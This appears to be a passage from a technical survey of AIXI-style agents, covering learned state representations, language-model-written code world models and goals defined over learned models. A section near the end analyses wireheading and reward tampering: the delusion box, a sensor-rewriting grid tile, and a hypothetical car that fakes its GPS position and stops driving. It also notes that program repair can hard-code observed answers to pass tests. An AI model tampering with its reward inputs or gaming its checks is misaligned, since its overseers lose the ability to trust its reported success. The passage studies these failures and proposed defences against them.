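Yang-Zhao and colleagues used their criterion in an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW. People write a large set of predicates in a formal logic, each a yes-or-no function of the agent's whole history. The agent selects a few dozen of them and uses their values as its state. It learns to predict the next state and reward with context trees that branch on these values instead of on the raw bits, much as Veness and colleagues had suggested. It plans with the same kind of tree search as MC-AIXI-CTW. Because its states recur, the planner can keep its search tree and value estimates throughout the agent's life.

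The selection method considers each possible reward separately so that common rewards don't obscure rare ones. For each reward, it finds the states and actions for which the odds of that reward exceed a threshold, represents them as a decision diagram, and deletes every predicate that never changes the result. The outcome depends on the order of the predicates, so the program repeats the procedure on 500 random groups of eight predicates and keeps those that remain in most of their trials.

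The main test was to control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, joined by 5,451 links taken from a real email network. In each cycle every person tests positive, tests negative or goes untested, which allows more than $10^{540}$ observations. The agent can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population or quarantine some share of it, with people ranked by how central they are in the network. It loses points for positive tests and for each vaccination, and twice as many for each person in quarantine as for each vaccination. It earns 2 points per person if it ends the epidemic.

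The method kept between 23 and 34 of the 1,489 predicates, depending on the experiment. Most of these described the observed infection rate, its rate of change, or how often the agent had recently taken each action. When positive tests carried a large penalty and the vaccine was weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost all the time and ended outbreaks quickly. With a stronger vaccine, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined at well-chosen moments. Two older methods that build states with decision trees, U-Tree and PARSS-DT, did not improve at all when given the same predicates.

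The agent's success depended on which features it kept. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced their selection method with random forest, a standard method, the same agent learned nothing useful in either of the two experiments where they compared the methods. Random forest had kept none of the predicates about the infection's rate of change, and they think this is probably why the agent failed.

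The agent also had clear weaknesses. It kept vaccinating people who already had the highest level of immunity, despite the penalty for doing so, because no combination of its predicates recorded how often each group had received the vaccine. When the penalty for positive tests was small and the vaccine weak, its actions looked almost random, though it earned more reward than a random policy would. The test shows that an AIXI-style agent can handle enormous observations if experts supply the right candidate features, but for camera images a network has to learn them. The test included no deep-learning agent, so it does not show whether logical features are better than learned ones.

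### What networks learn to keep

A network keeps whatever lowers its training loss, which may differ from what the agent needs. Suppose that in each cycle the agent sees a new black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels. One pixel shows which of two doors gives a reward of 1; the other door gives 0. That pixel is equally likely to be black or white, independently of all the other pixels and all earlier pictures. An agent that keeps this pixel can get a reward of 1 in every cycle. Without it, the agent can only guess, and its expected reward is 0.5.

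**Reconstructing the picture.** An autoencoder compresses a picture into a small state, and a second network redraws the picture from that state. The usual loss is the squared error averaged over pixels. If the state omits the door pixel, the best guess for it is 0.5, and the squared error of 0.25 adds 0.00006 to the loss when averaged over 4,096 pixels. Under log loss, omitting the door pixel adds 1 bit, the same as any other random pixel, so omitting a patch of flickering static with 100 pixels adds 100 times as much. Neither loss trains a network with limited capacity to favor the pixel on which the reward depends.

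Even a perfect copy of the current frame may not be enough, since one frame does not show which way a ball is moving or whether a lamp has just gone out. To meet the strictest condition, the state must keep information from earlier observations and be sufficient to predict the next percept correctly under every action. Dreamer, a planner that learns inside its own model, combines reconstruction with predictions of the next state and the reward, which gives the network a separate training signal for keeping the door pixel.

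Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) argues that models should not have to predict every detail, such as each leaf on a tree. It proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which one encoder represents the present input, another represents a later or hidden part, and a predictor estimates the second representation from the first. The loss compares representations instead of pixels, so the encoders can drop unpredictable details.

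This architecture is the world model in LeCun's six-part blueprint for a complete agent. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and the world model predicts how it will change. A cost module measures how bad a state is, using built-in costs and a trained critic that estimates future costs. An actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, a short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to the task. Like AIXI, the agent predicts and plans, but it plans over learned representations and does not average over all computable worlds.

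The encoders can collapse, giving every input the same representation, which makes the prediction error zero but the state useless. LeCun therefore added terms to the training objective that reward representations for carrying information about their inputs. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces a collection of earlier tricks with one term that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this distribution minimises the expected error on later tasks that the designer does not yet know. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses the same kind of term to train an encoder and an action-dependent predictor together, directly from pixels.

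*V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025) showed that such representations can support planning. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions as input. Robot arms in new laboratories could then pick up and move objects. The planner tried action sequences in the model and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the representation of a goal image.

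None of this makes the encoder keep the door pixel. In the example the pixel changes at random, so the current picture contains no information about its next value. Keeping the pixel makes the encoder's target harder to predict, so dropping it lowers the prediction loss. The terms against collapse do not help, because the encoder can satisfy them with other, more predictable content. LeCun's design treats unpredictable details as noise, which is appropriate for leaves but not for this pixel. If the pixel kept its value for many frames, it would be predictable and training would favor keeping it.

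**Predicting the next state and the reward.** Keeping the door pixel helps a network that must also predict the reward, and a network that predicts both correctly meets the Markov condition. The condition requires only that the state predict as well as the whole history would, but a training loss usually also penalises states that are hard to predict. Measured in bits, keeping the pixel adds 1 bit to the loss for the next state and removes 1 bit from the loss for the reward, so the two cancel out. If the right door gives a reward only one time in ten, the pixel removes only about 0.05 bits from the reward loss for an agent that explores at random, and it still adds 1 bit to the next-state loss. Hutter's code-length score has the same bias. The designer can reduce it by giving the reward more weight in the loss or by not penalising unpredictability that the full history could not remove.

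**Predicting reward and value.** A network that learns only to predict the reward and value of each action keeps the door pixel and can discard the other 4,095. If its values are accurate for every action, it meets the optimal-value condition. Those values are hard to learn because, until the agent has received some rewards, every history appears equally valuable and training doesn't teach the network to tell them apart.

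| Training objective | Condition it meets if training fully succeeds | How its failure shows in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the present picture | None, unless one picture contains all that matters | Redrawn pictures look right but lack a small object, and tasks that need memory fail |
| Predict every next percept | All future percepts | Average loss is low, yet the agent does no better than chance where a small detail decides |
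| Predict the next representation | None by itself | Loss is close to zero while different scenes get nearly the same state, or states vary but omit signals that change at random |
| Predict the next state and reward | Rewards and next states | Predictions are good in ordinary cycles and miss rare rewards |
| Predict reward and value | Optimal values | Learning stalls until rewards arrive, and performance drops to chance when the task changes |

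A builder can test for these failures without knowing how the network works inside, by changing only the detail that should decide the action and checking whether the state changes too. If the state stays the same, training the planner further won't help. If the state changes and the agent still chooses badly, the fault is in a later part of the agent.

### When the reward changes

Suppose the payment now depends on a second pixel that had no effect before. An agent whose state keeps only the first pixel falls back to 0.5, and relearning the values does not help, because its state is the same for pictures that require different doors. The same thing happens with real pictures. Hutter remarks that small details of an image do not matter when driving a car but can show a buyer whether a painting is an original or a copy.

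We could try to protect the agent by preserving the optimal values for every reward it might ever receive. That leads straight back to the strictest condition. Take the reward "1 if the next percept is $x$, otherwise 0" and let the agent care only about the next cycle. The value of an action is then

$$Q^*(h,a)=P(x\mid h,a).$$

A map that preserves these values for every $x$ preserves the probability of every possible next percept. A state that must work for any possible reward therefore has to include information about the clouds.

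AIXI does not face this choice, even though its formula contains only one kind of reward. Its hypotheses include worlds in which the rule for rewards changes later, so the value of a fact includes its possible use in a future task. In principle, the optimal-value condition also covers such changes if $Q^*$ refers to the agent's whole life. But a network estimates values from the rewards it has received, which contain no evidence about a task that nobody has set yet.

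A general agent therefore needs a state that holds more information than its present reward requires but less than a full record of its percepts. One option is to train a broad representation on prediction, then select a small part of it for each task. *V-JEPA 2* does roughly this, using one encoder with different goal images. But any detail the encoder drops is unavailable for every later task.

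The agent can reduce that risk by storing its raw observations, even though it does not use them for everyday decisions. A million black-and-white pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, at 512 bytes each, take up about half a gigabyte. Hutter's feature search already needs such a record, because it recomputes the states for every new map. When the task changes, the agent can train a new map on old pictures instead of collecting them again. But the stored rewards belong to the old task, so someone has to specify the new goal in a form the agent can apply to its records.

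## Having a network write programs as world models

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a practical agent can keep them in that form if it has a fast enough way to find good ones. Listing every program is infeasible, but a language model can propose candidates directly because it has trained on a great deal of human-written code. It reads a record of what the agent saw and did, then writes a few short programs to predict the next observation. The agent checks each program against its history, drops or down-weights those that predict badly, and plans with those that remain.

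Researchers call such a program a code world model. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built WorldCoder, an early code world model agent that describes its whole environment in one Python program. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) added a search method that uses feedback from failed attempts to debug the code. According to *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), these methods needed little data but had not worked beyond text games and simple grid worlds.

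Programs are attractive as world models because a rule such as "the player moves two pixels left when the action is LEFT" also applies in places the agent has never visited. Networks can miss such rules even with plenty of data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention that Diamond, a neural world model, still sometimes predicted that the player would walk through a wall after training on almost 100 hours of play.

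### Turning observations into objects

A program can be short only if it has the right variables. The rule about moving left needs a variable for the player's position, so perception has to turn each frame into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. It also has to give an object the same name in every frame. If it swaps the names of two balls, both seem to jump across the screen, and no simple law of motion fits. Many rules also need relations between objects, such as "touching" or "standing on".

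PoE-World gets its objects from OCAtari, a tool that extracts them from Atari games. The tool was not reliable enough, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues patched it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. A demonstration with 1,000 frames and ten objects per frame contains 10,000 labels, so even a detector that is right 99.9% of the time would get about ten wrong.

Suppose the detector misses a skull in the frame where the player touches it and dies. The correct rule, that touching a skull kills the player, then fails to predict the death. An agent that requires a perfect fit will reject the rule. If it instead has the language model repair the program, the model may add a special case in which the player dies at that spot even when no skull is there. The repaired program fits the history, but the planner will avoid a harmless place.

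ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, avoids part of this problem. The agent receives each frame as an exact 64 by 64 grid of symbols, so it never misreads a cell, but it still has to work out which cells form an object. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) treat the objects as hypotheses that new evidence can revise along with the rules. They report that their system raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4%. This compares the complete system with the model alone, so it does not show how much treating objects as hypotheses contributed.

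### Proposing many small programs

WorldCoder has to find one program that explains everything at once. In PoE-World, the language model reads a few transitions at a time and writes many small programs, called experts, each of which covers one regularity. The system turns each expert's output into a probability distribution with a peak at the value the expert predicts and a little probability everywhere else. It then multiplies the distributions:

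$$p(o\mid h)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(o\mid h)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $h$ is the history, $o$ is the next value of some attribute of an object, and $\theta_i$ is the weight of expert $i$. Suppose the player's speed can be −2, 0 or 2. An expert for the LEFT action gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an expert for walls gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.88 that the player stops at the wall. An expert that makes no prediction about speed gives every value the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

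Training fits the weights by minimising log loss on the history, then deletes experts with very low weights. Each expert predicts only part of the percept, unlike a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture, which has to predict all of it. The agent can therefore replace one bad expert without rewriting the others.

PoE-World assumes that the attributes are independent given the history. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the model therefore misses constraints and correlations between its parts. If a ball bounces either up and left or down and right, with equal probability, the model assigns a probability of one quarter to up and right, which never happens. PoE-World partly compensates with extra rules that exclude impossible scenes.

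Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World and WorldCoder less than a minute of recorded play, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice. They compared them with PPO, a standard method that trains a network by trial and error. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and a positive score in Montezuma's Revenge requires collecting a key:

| Agent | Steps of practice | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
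| WorldCoder with a planner | up to 3,000 | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | up to 3,000 | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World also collected the key on a rearranged map with more enemies and ladders, without a new demonstration. Its model of Montezuma's Revenge had over 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that do not exist in the game.

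Despite the score of 100, planning succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts on the original map, and in 2 of 9 without the rules against impossible scenes. At Pong, PPO became far better than PoE-World with enough practice. These tests show that programs have an advantage in how little data they need, but not in final performance.

### Weighing programs against the history

The theory says how to choose between competing programs. Suppose program A is 10 bits shorter than program B, so A starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Both predict a series of yes-or-no observations. A gives each of 20 observations a probability of 0.5, while B gives each a probability of 0.9. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which is worth 0.85 bits. After 20 observations B has gained about 17 bits and is about 7 bits ahead:

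$$2^{-10}\times 1.8^{20}\approx 124.$$

The odds are now roughly 120 to 1 in favour of B, which overtook A at the twelfth observation.

A few perception errors can reverse this result. If the detector misreports one of the 20 observations, so that B gave the recorded value a probability of only 0.1, the odds in favor of B fall by a factor of nine, to about 14 to 1. Two such errors reduce them to 1.5 to 1, and three put A ahead by about 6 to 1. A single error permanently rules out a program that gives all its predictions a probability of 1, which is a reason to leave some probability for other values, as PoE-World does.

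The starting odds also depend on how we measure length. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text, so a longer variable name could change the odds a thousandfold. A sensible measure would ignore the length of variable names.

Di Franco (2010), in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, proposed applying this kind of weighing to recurrent networks instead of written code. Each network is a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its description length, which depends on how precisely its parameters must be specified. But the suggested number of sampled networks doubles with every extra parameter, so 30 parameters would need about a billion samples. The paper contains no experiments.

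### Checking and repairing the code

Most code world models use a simpler test than Bayes' rule: a program must reproduce the recorded history exactly. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied this test to ten two-player games, four of which they had invented. For each game, they gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of the rules and records of five matches. The model wrote functions that compute the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and whether the game has ended, and each recorded transition was used to test this code.

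When a test fails, the error message goes back to the language model, which writes a new version. The system keeps the old versions too, so it can return to one of them if a repair leads nowhere. Like WorldCoder, it chooses which version to repair next by Thompson sampling, a randomised rule that here favours versions which pass many tests or have had few repairs. Leduc poker took about four calls to the language model on average, and the invented card game Hand of War took 144. Gin rummy used up the limit of 500 calls, and the resulting code still got between a fifth and a quarter of new transitions wrong. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's complicated scoring.

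In card games the agent also has to guess the hidden cards, so the language model writes a second program that proposes a hidden sequence of deals and moves that could explain the agent's observations. The agent replays this sequence in the world model and checks that it produces the same observations. Passing this check shows that the sequence is possible. A Bayesian agent would also need the program to propose sequences with the right probabilities, which the check does not test.

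The finished agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, using 1,000 simulations per move. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games, all but Hand of War. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as the same planner using the game's true code. Its good result in gin rummy is weaker evidence, because Gemini played that game very badly.

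### Passing every test and still losing

Lehrach and colleagues gave their agent written rules, whereas a universal agent has to infer them. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested what happens when the written rules are incomplete. He added a tiebreak to a small board game. The tiebreak decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program without this rule can match every recorded transition and be right about more than 98% of the states its planner visits. In 4,800 games, an agent that plays equivalently to such a program had a win rate of 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for an agent with the true rules.

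The expected damage is

$$\text{cost of the missing rule}\times(1-r)^N,$$

where $r$ is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and $N$ is the number of games in the test. The second factor is the chance that none of them does. With $r=0.025$, five random games miss the rule 88% of the time, and a hundred miss it 8% of the time.

More examples did not solve the problem. The language models, all from the GPT-5 family, failed to infer the missing rule even when given transitions that depended on it. This is consistent with the objection of Zenil and colleagues that language models do not infer programs, though Aguilar Martín tested few models and games.

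PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly for only 31% of random test frames from Montezuma's Revenge, yet its planner could still reach the key. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for planning, which depends more on whether the model's errors affect the choice of action.

A better test includes the situations that a competent planner seeks out. In a game that Aguilar Martín designed to expose a faulty model of hidden information, 2,000 random playthroughs revealed no errors. Replacing one of them with a playthrough by a reliable planner was enough to reject the model. However, an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have a reliable planner.

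AIXI is partly protected from this error because it keeps every program that fits its observations so far. Programs with and without the tiebreak stay in the mixture, and the first game that the tiebreak decides shifts weight to the programs that include it. An agent with a single program has to notice the error and write a new program.

### Coding agents that maintain their own model

Newer systems leave most of the loop to one coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) told such an agent to write a simulator of each game, replay the game's history in it, simplify the code and plan with it. A helper program carries out a plan one action at a time and stops when the real frame differs from the predicted one. The system repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with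 shared rules, but does not calculate description lengths.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov suspects that it failed some games because it committed too early to one wrong model and kept refining it. He suggests developing several models in parallel, which would be closer to AIXI's mixture.

A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tested whether the simulator was necessary. It compared an agent that only had to describe the game in words with three that also had to maintain a simulator. One of the three had no further requirement, one had to simplify the simulator, and one had to simplify it and check it exactly against the history. The version with exact checks scored highest in all four settings of the main study, though sometimes narrowly and at a much higher cost. With GPT-5.5,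 requiring a simulator without simplification or checks lowered the score in both settings, from 58.9 to 51.2 and from 72.5 to 69.7. Each version played each game only once, so small differences could be chance.

With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the agent that kept its world model in words also completed every public level. This suggests that a strong model doesn't need a permanent simulator for games of this kind. Programs may still have helped, since the agent could write and run short scripts at any time. The games were also public before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, so they may have been in its training data.

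### The language model as a prior

A language model is more likely to write some programs than others, and these probabilities can act as a prior. Let $q(p)$ be the probability that it writes program $p$ before it has seen any data. If the agent samples many deterministic programs, keeps those that reproduce its history and averages their predictions, it approximates a Bayesian mixture with prior $q$. To recover Solomonoff's weights, the agent has to multiply each sampled program's weight by $2^{-\ell(p)}/q(p)$. Multiplying by $2^{-\ell(p)}$ alone would give a prior proportional to $q(p)\,2^{-\ell(p)}$.

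When the language model repairs a program, its prompt contains the history, so the data influence which programs the agent considers as well as how it scores them. A program can then pass every test because the model copied the observed answers into special cases. A length penalty is most useful here, since each special case makes the program longer.

In principle, this prior could still cover all computable environments if the language model gave every symbol some probability at every step and its output had no maximum length. Real outputs have a maximum length, so they can contain only finitely many programs. In practice, the number of samples is a much tighter limit. If the chance of writing any program with the right behaviour is 1 in 100, 500 independent attempts will find one more than 99% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, all 500 will fail 99.95% of the time, and the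 agent will then never consider the true environment, even though the prior gives it positive probability.

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) points out that language models do not search a space of programs by listing every program in it. This makes them fast, but no one can say which programs a given number of attempts will cover. Their biases help in games that resemble those people usually make, but can cause errors in others. WorldCoder's imaginary bullets may be one such error. Rodionov also cites an analysis of 160 ARC-AGI-3 attempts in which agents sometimes applied ideas from a familiar game that did not fit the new one.

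A builder can limit the damage by reserving a small part of the mixture for a general fallback such as context tree weighting, as Zenil and colleagues did with their counting rule. This keeps the predictions from being much worse than the fallback's, but it makes the agent universal only if the fallback is universal.

### CompressARC: a short description without a language model

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, looked for short descriptions without using a language model. Their system, CompressARC, trains a network of only 76,000 parameters on a single puzzle, starting from random weights. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, plus one input grid whose output is missing.

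The network turns a set of random numbers $z$ into a complete puzzle, including the missing grid. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution of $z$ to minimise

$$\text{bits to specify }z+\text{bits to correct errors in the known grids}.$$

The missing grid adds nothing to this total, so the network can fill it in with anything. The hope is that a short description of the known grids will also produce the right answer for the missing one. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position. After training, $z$ contained little more than the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions.

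CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses per puzzle and about 20 minutes of training on each. A standard image network that also trained only on the puzzle at hand solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on internet data, solved 87.5% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

The loss leaves out the length of the trained weights, so a low loss doesn't make them a short program. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights take up 1.2 million bits, whereas listing a 20 by 20 grid in ten colours takes about 1,300. Liao and Gu admit that ignoring the weights is "somewhat reckless". Much of the prior knowledge is in the network's design, which they built by hand around the symmetries of these puzzles and operations that often help to solve them.

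The design also limits what the network can learn. CompressARC can fill gaps, crop pictures and connect dots, but it cannot count, repeat an operation many times or simulate the behaviour of an agent. These limits matter more for planning than for static puzzles, because a world model used for planning has to predict the results of long sequences of actions.

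## Stating the agent's goal in terms of a learned model

A world model predicts what will happen, but the agent also needs to know which of the predicted futures are good. AIXI learns this from the reward in each percept, so its designers don't have to express the goal in the concepts its programs will contain, which they don't know in advance. The alternative is a utility function, which gives a value to each state of the world as the agent's model describes it, such as 1 if a diamond is in a box and 0 if it isn't.

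### What an agent gains by controlling its inputs

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward the agent should get, $\check r$, from the reward it observes, $r=d(\check r)$. The function $d$ depends on the state of the world. It normally leaves the reward unchanged, but an agent that can reach its own sensors or reward channel may be able to replace it with a function that always returns the maximum reward. Because the agent maximises $r$, it would then have no reason to do the task.

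Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this choice by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.7 per cycle without the box and would get 1 with it. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to such a box existing. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Doing without it is worth at most $0.7P+(1-P)$, because rewards cannot exceed 1 even in a world with no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once $P$ is above 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and exploring can raise $P$ that far. *AIXIjs* includes a small grid world with a tile that lets the agent change its sensors so that every reward reads about $10^{16}$, which is more than it can get by any policy that leaves the sensors alone.

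Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with that program's inputs. In their hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. They point out that an agent has some reason to leave its inputs alone if it needs them to navigate. Giving the reward program a separate camera removes this reason, so that camera needs more protection than a shared one.

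### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the states of that model. He uses the single most probable model $q$ instead of AIXI's mixture. If $h$ is the history and $z$ a possible sequence of the model's internal states, the utility is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

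In one of his examples, the environment contains a yes-or-no variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. It can also flip a switch that lets it replace its observation of the variable with any value. An agent that keeps observing the variable is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so its utility averages 0.875. If it flips the switch, it can make its observations match every prediction, but its model still contains the real variable, which it can no longer observe. The agent doesn't flip the switch because doing so would lower its expected utility to 0.5.

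The same thing happens whenever good choices depend on knowing the state, because false observations make the agent less certain of the state. The argument is weaker in a fully predictable environment because, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model of it no longer needs to observe it. He supports the proposal with two examples and does not claim a proof for agents in general. He does prove, under some assumptions, that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain will not rewrite its utility function.

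The weak point is the earlier step of finding the valued thing inside the model. The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned anything, so the goal must describe something that the model will later contain. In Hibbard's other example the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because there is exactly one such variable. For a real agent he imagines "1 when John Smith is healthy", with names, pictures and recordings to identify John Smith, and he leaves the matching to recognition algorithms. The agent fails or keeps searching if nothing in the model matches, and the goal is ambiguous if two things do.

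Stating a goal in terms of a learned model is easier when people can read the model's variables. A program written by a language model may have a variable called `player_x`, while a neural network's state may be a thousand unnamed numbers that someone has to train a second network to interpret. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Hibbard's idea solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. Training a model on prediction also creates no pressure for it to represent progress on the task unless some future observation could reveal that progress.

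Further training can change how a learned model represents its beliefs, which can break a reward function defined on the earlier representation. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that depends only on these numbers would now encourage the opposite behaviour.

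### Carrying a goal over to a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the general problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things its model says exist. Suppose an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms as distinct objects, its goal refers to nothing.

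De Blanc's remedy is a map $\phi$ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The new state $s$ then has the value

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

To find $\phi$, he also introduces a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other through the two maps. Let $T^x$ hold a model's transition probabilities for action $x$, let $A$ hold the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for old and new. The maps should minimise

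$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the states. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's explanation in words, because the matrices in his printed formula do not fit together.)

His example is a corridor that the agent believed had four cells but that turns out to have five. A case with three old cells can be worked by hand. The old model has a left end, a middle and a right end, and the new model has cells 1 to 5. In both models, the agent can step left or right, stays put if it walks into a wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

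The obvious translation makes cell 1 the left end, cell 5 the right end and everything between them the middle. With the best $\psi$ to go with it, this scores about 12.7. Changing only the translation of cell 3, the exact centre, gives lower and therefore better scores:

| Translation of cell 3 | Score | Value of cell 3 if the goal is "right end" | Value of cell 3 if the goal is "middle" |
|---|---|---|---|
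| Middle | 12.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.36 left end, 0.28 middle, 0.36 right end | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 middle, 0.6 right end | 11.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 left end, 0.4 middle | 11.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The centre, cell 3, becomes partly an end because of how the agent moves. A step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, an inner cell. In the old model, a step left from the middle wrongly predicts the left end, while a step left from the right end correctly predicts the middle. Treating cell 3 as partly the right end therefore improves predictions of movement but somewhat worsens predictions of what the agent sees there. Stepping right gives an equally good reason to treat cell 3 as partly the left end.

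For an agent that wants to stand at the right end, cell 5 keeps its value of 1 under every translation, so the agent still goes there if it can. If something blocks cell 5, the last two translations differ on whether cell 3 has any value, and the criterion does not favour either because they are mirror images. The result is worse for an agent that wanted to stand in the middle of the corridor, which would now value cells 2 and 4 at 1 and the exact centre at 0.4. The criterion is based on similarity between the models and includes no information about why anyone wanted the agent in the middle.

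Even better maps may exist for this case. In the four-cell version, de Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times and found several local optima. The best one divided the central cell about equally between the two old inner cells. It also gave the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is not tractable for large models.

More recent work identifies some concepts that are certain to survive the change. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two models that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the other model's hidden variables if the observations are independent of each other given that variable and each observation alone determines it. This is because whatever two observations have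 in common must pass through the hidden variables of any model that explains the connection between them. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee.

Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, every large chunk has the same temperature, and the details of separate chunks are otherwise unrelated. De Blanc's thermostat could therefore keep its goal if the old and new physics agree about the chunks. This argument doesn't apply to "middle of the corridor", because the agent sees the same thing in all the inner cells. The theorem also assumes that the old and new models agree on the relevant observations, but an agent usually replaces a model because the new one predicts something differently.

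### Utility functions over histories

A goal defined on the history of actions and percepts needs no translation when the agent's model changes, because the history stays the same. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function of the history, with or without rewards. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility almost completely. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent gets $1-1/t$ for pressing a button for the first time at step $t$. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

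Some of AIXI's programs print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify and remove them all, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. AIXI's usual formula implicitly settles what the missing probability means for the agent, but if we drop the reward, we have to decide this explicitly.

When the probabilities a hypothesis gives to what comes next sum to less than one, the missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies, which requires assigning a utility to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to read it as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis no longer predicts what comes next. They then use the Choquet integral, which amounts to giving the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. A third option is to ignore hypotheses that have stopped making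 predictions and rescale the rest.

The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of ½ that the percepts stop before the payment. A reward at step $t$ counts $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. Let $d$ be the value of a future in which the percepts have stopped. The value of always taking action 2 satisfies

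$$V=\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac12V\big)+\tfrac12 d.$$

If stopping means death, with a value of 0, then $V=2/3$ and the agent should play safe. Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Then $d=1$ and $V=4/3$, so the agent should take the risk. Rescaling leaves the risk out of the calculation and gives $V=2$. The death and ignorance readings give the same value when the lowest possible reward is zero, which is why the issue rarely comes up.

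The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If the utility function is lower semicomputable, as AIXI's sum over programs is, then the value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable. Under the death reading, this is generally not true when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

The same question will arise in practice for agents with program-based models. A program written by a language model may crash or run out of time in an unfamiliar situation, and the planner must still assign that branch a value. Treating the crash as a zero would make the agent avoid situations its model does not cover if utilities are normally positive, and seek them out if utilities are normally negative.

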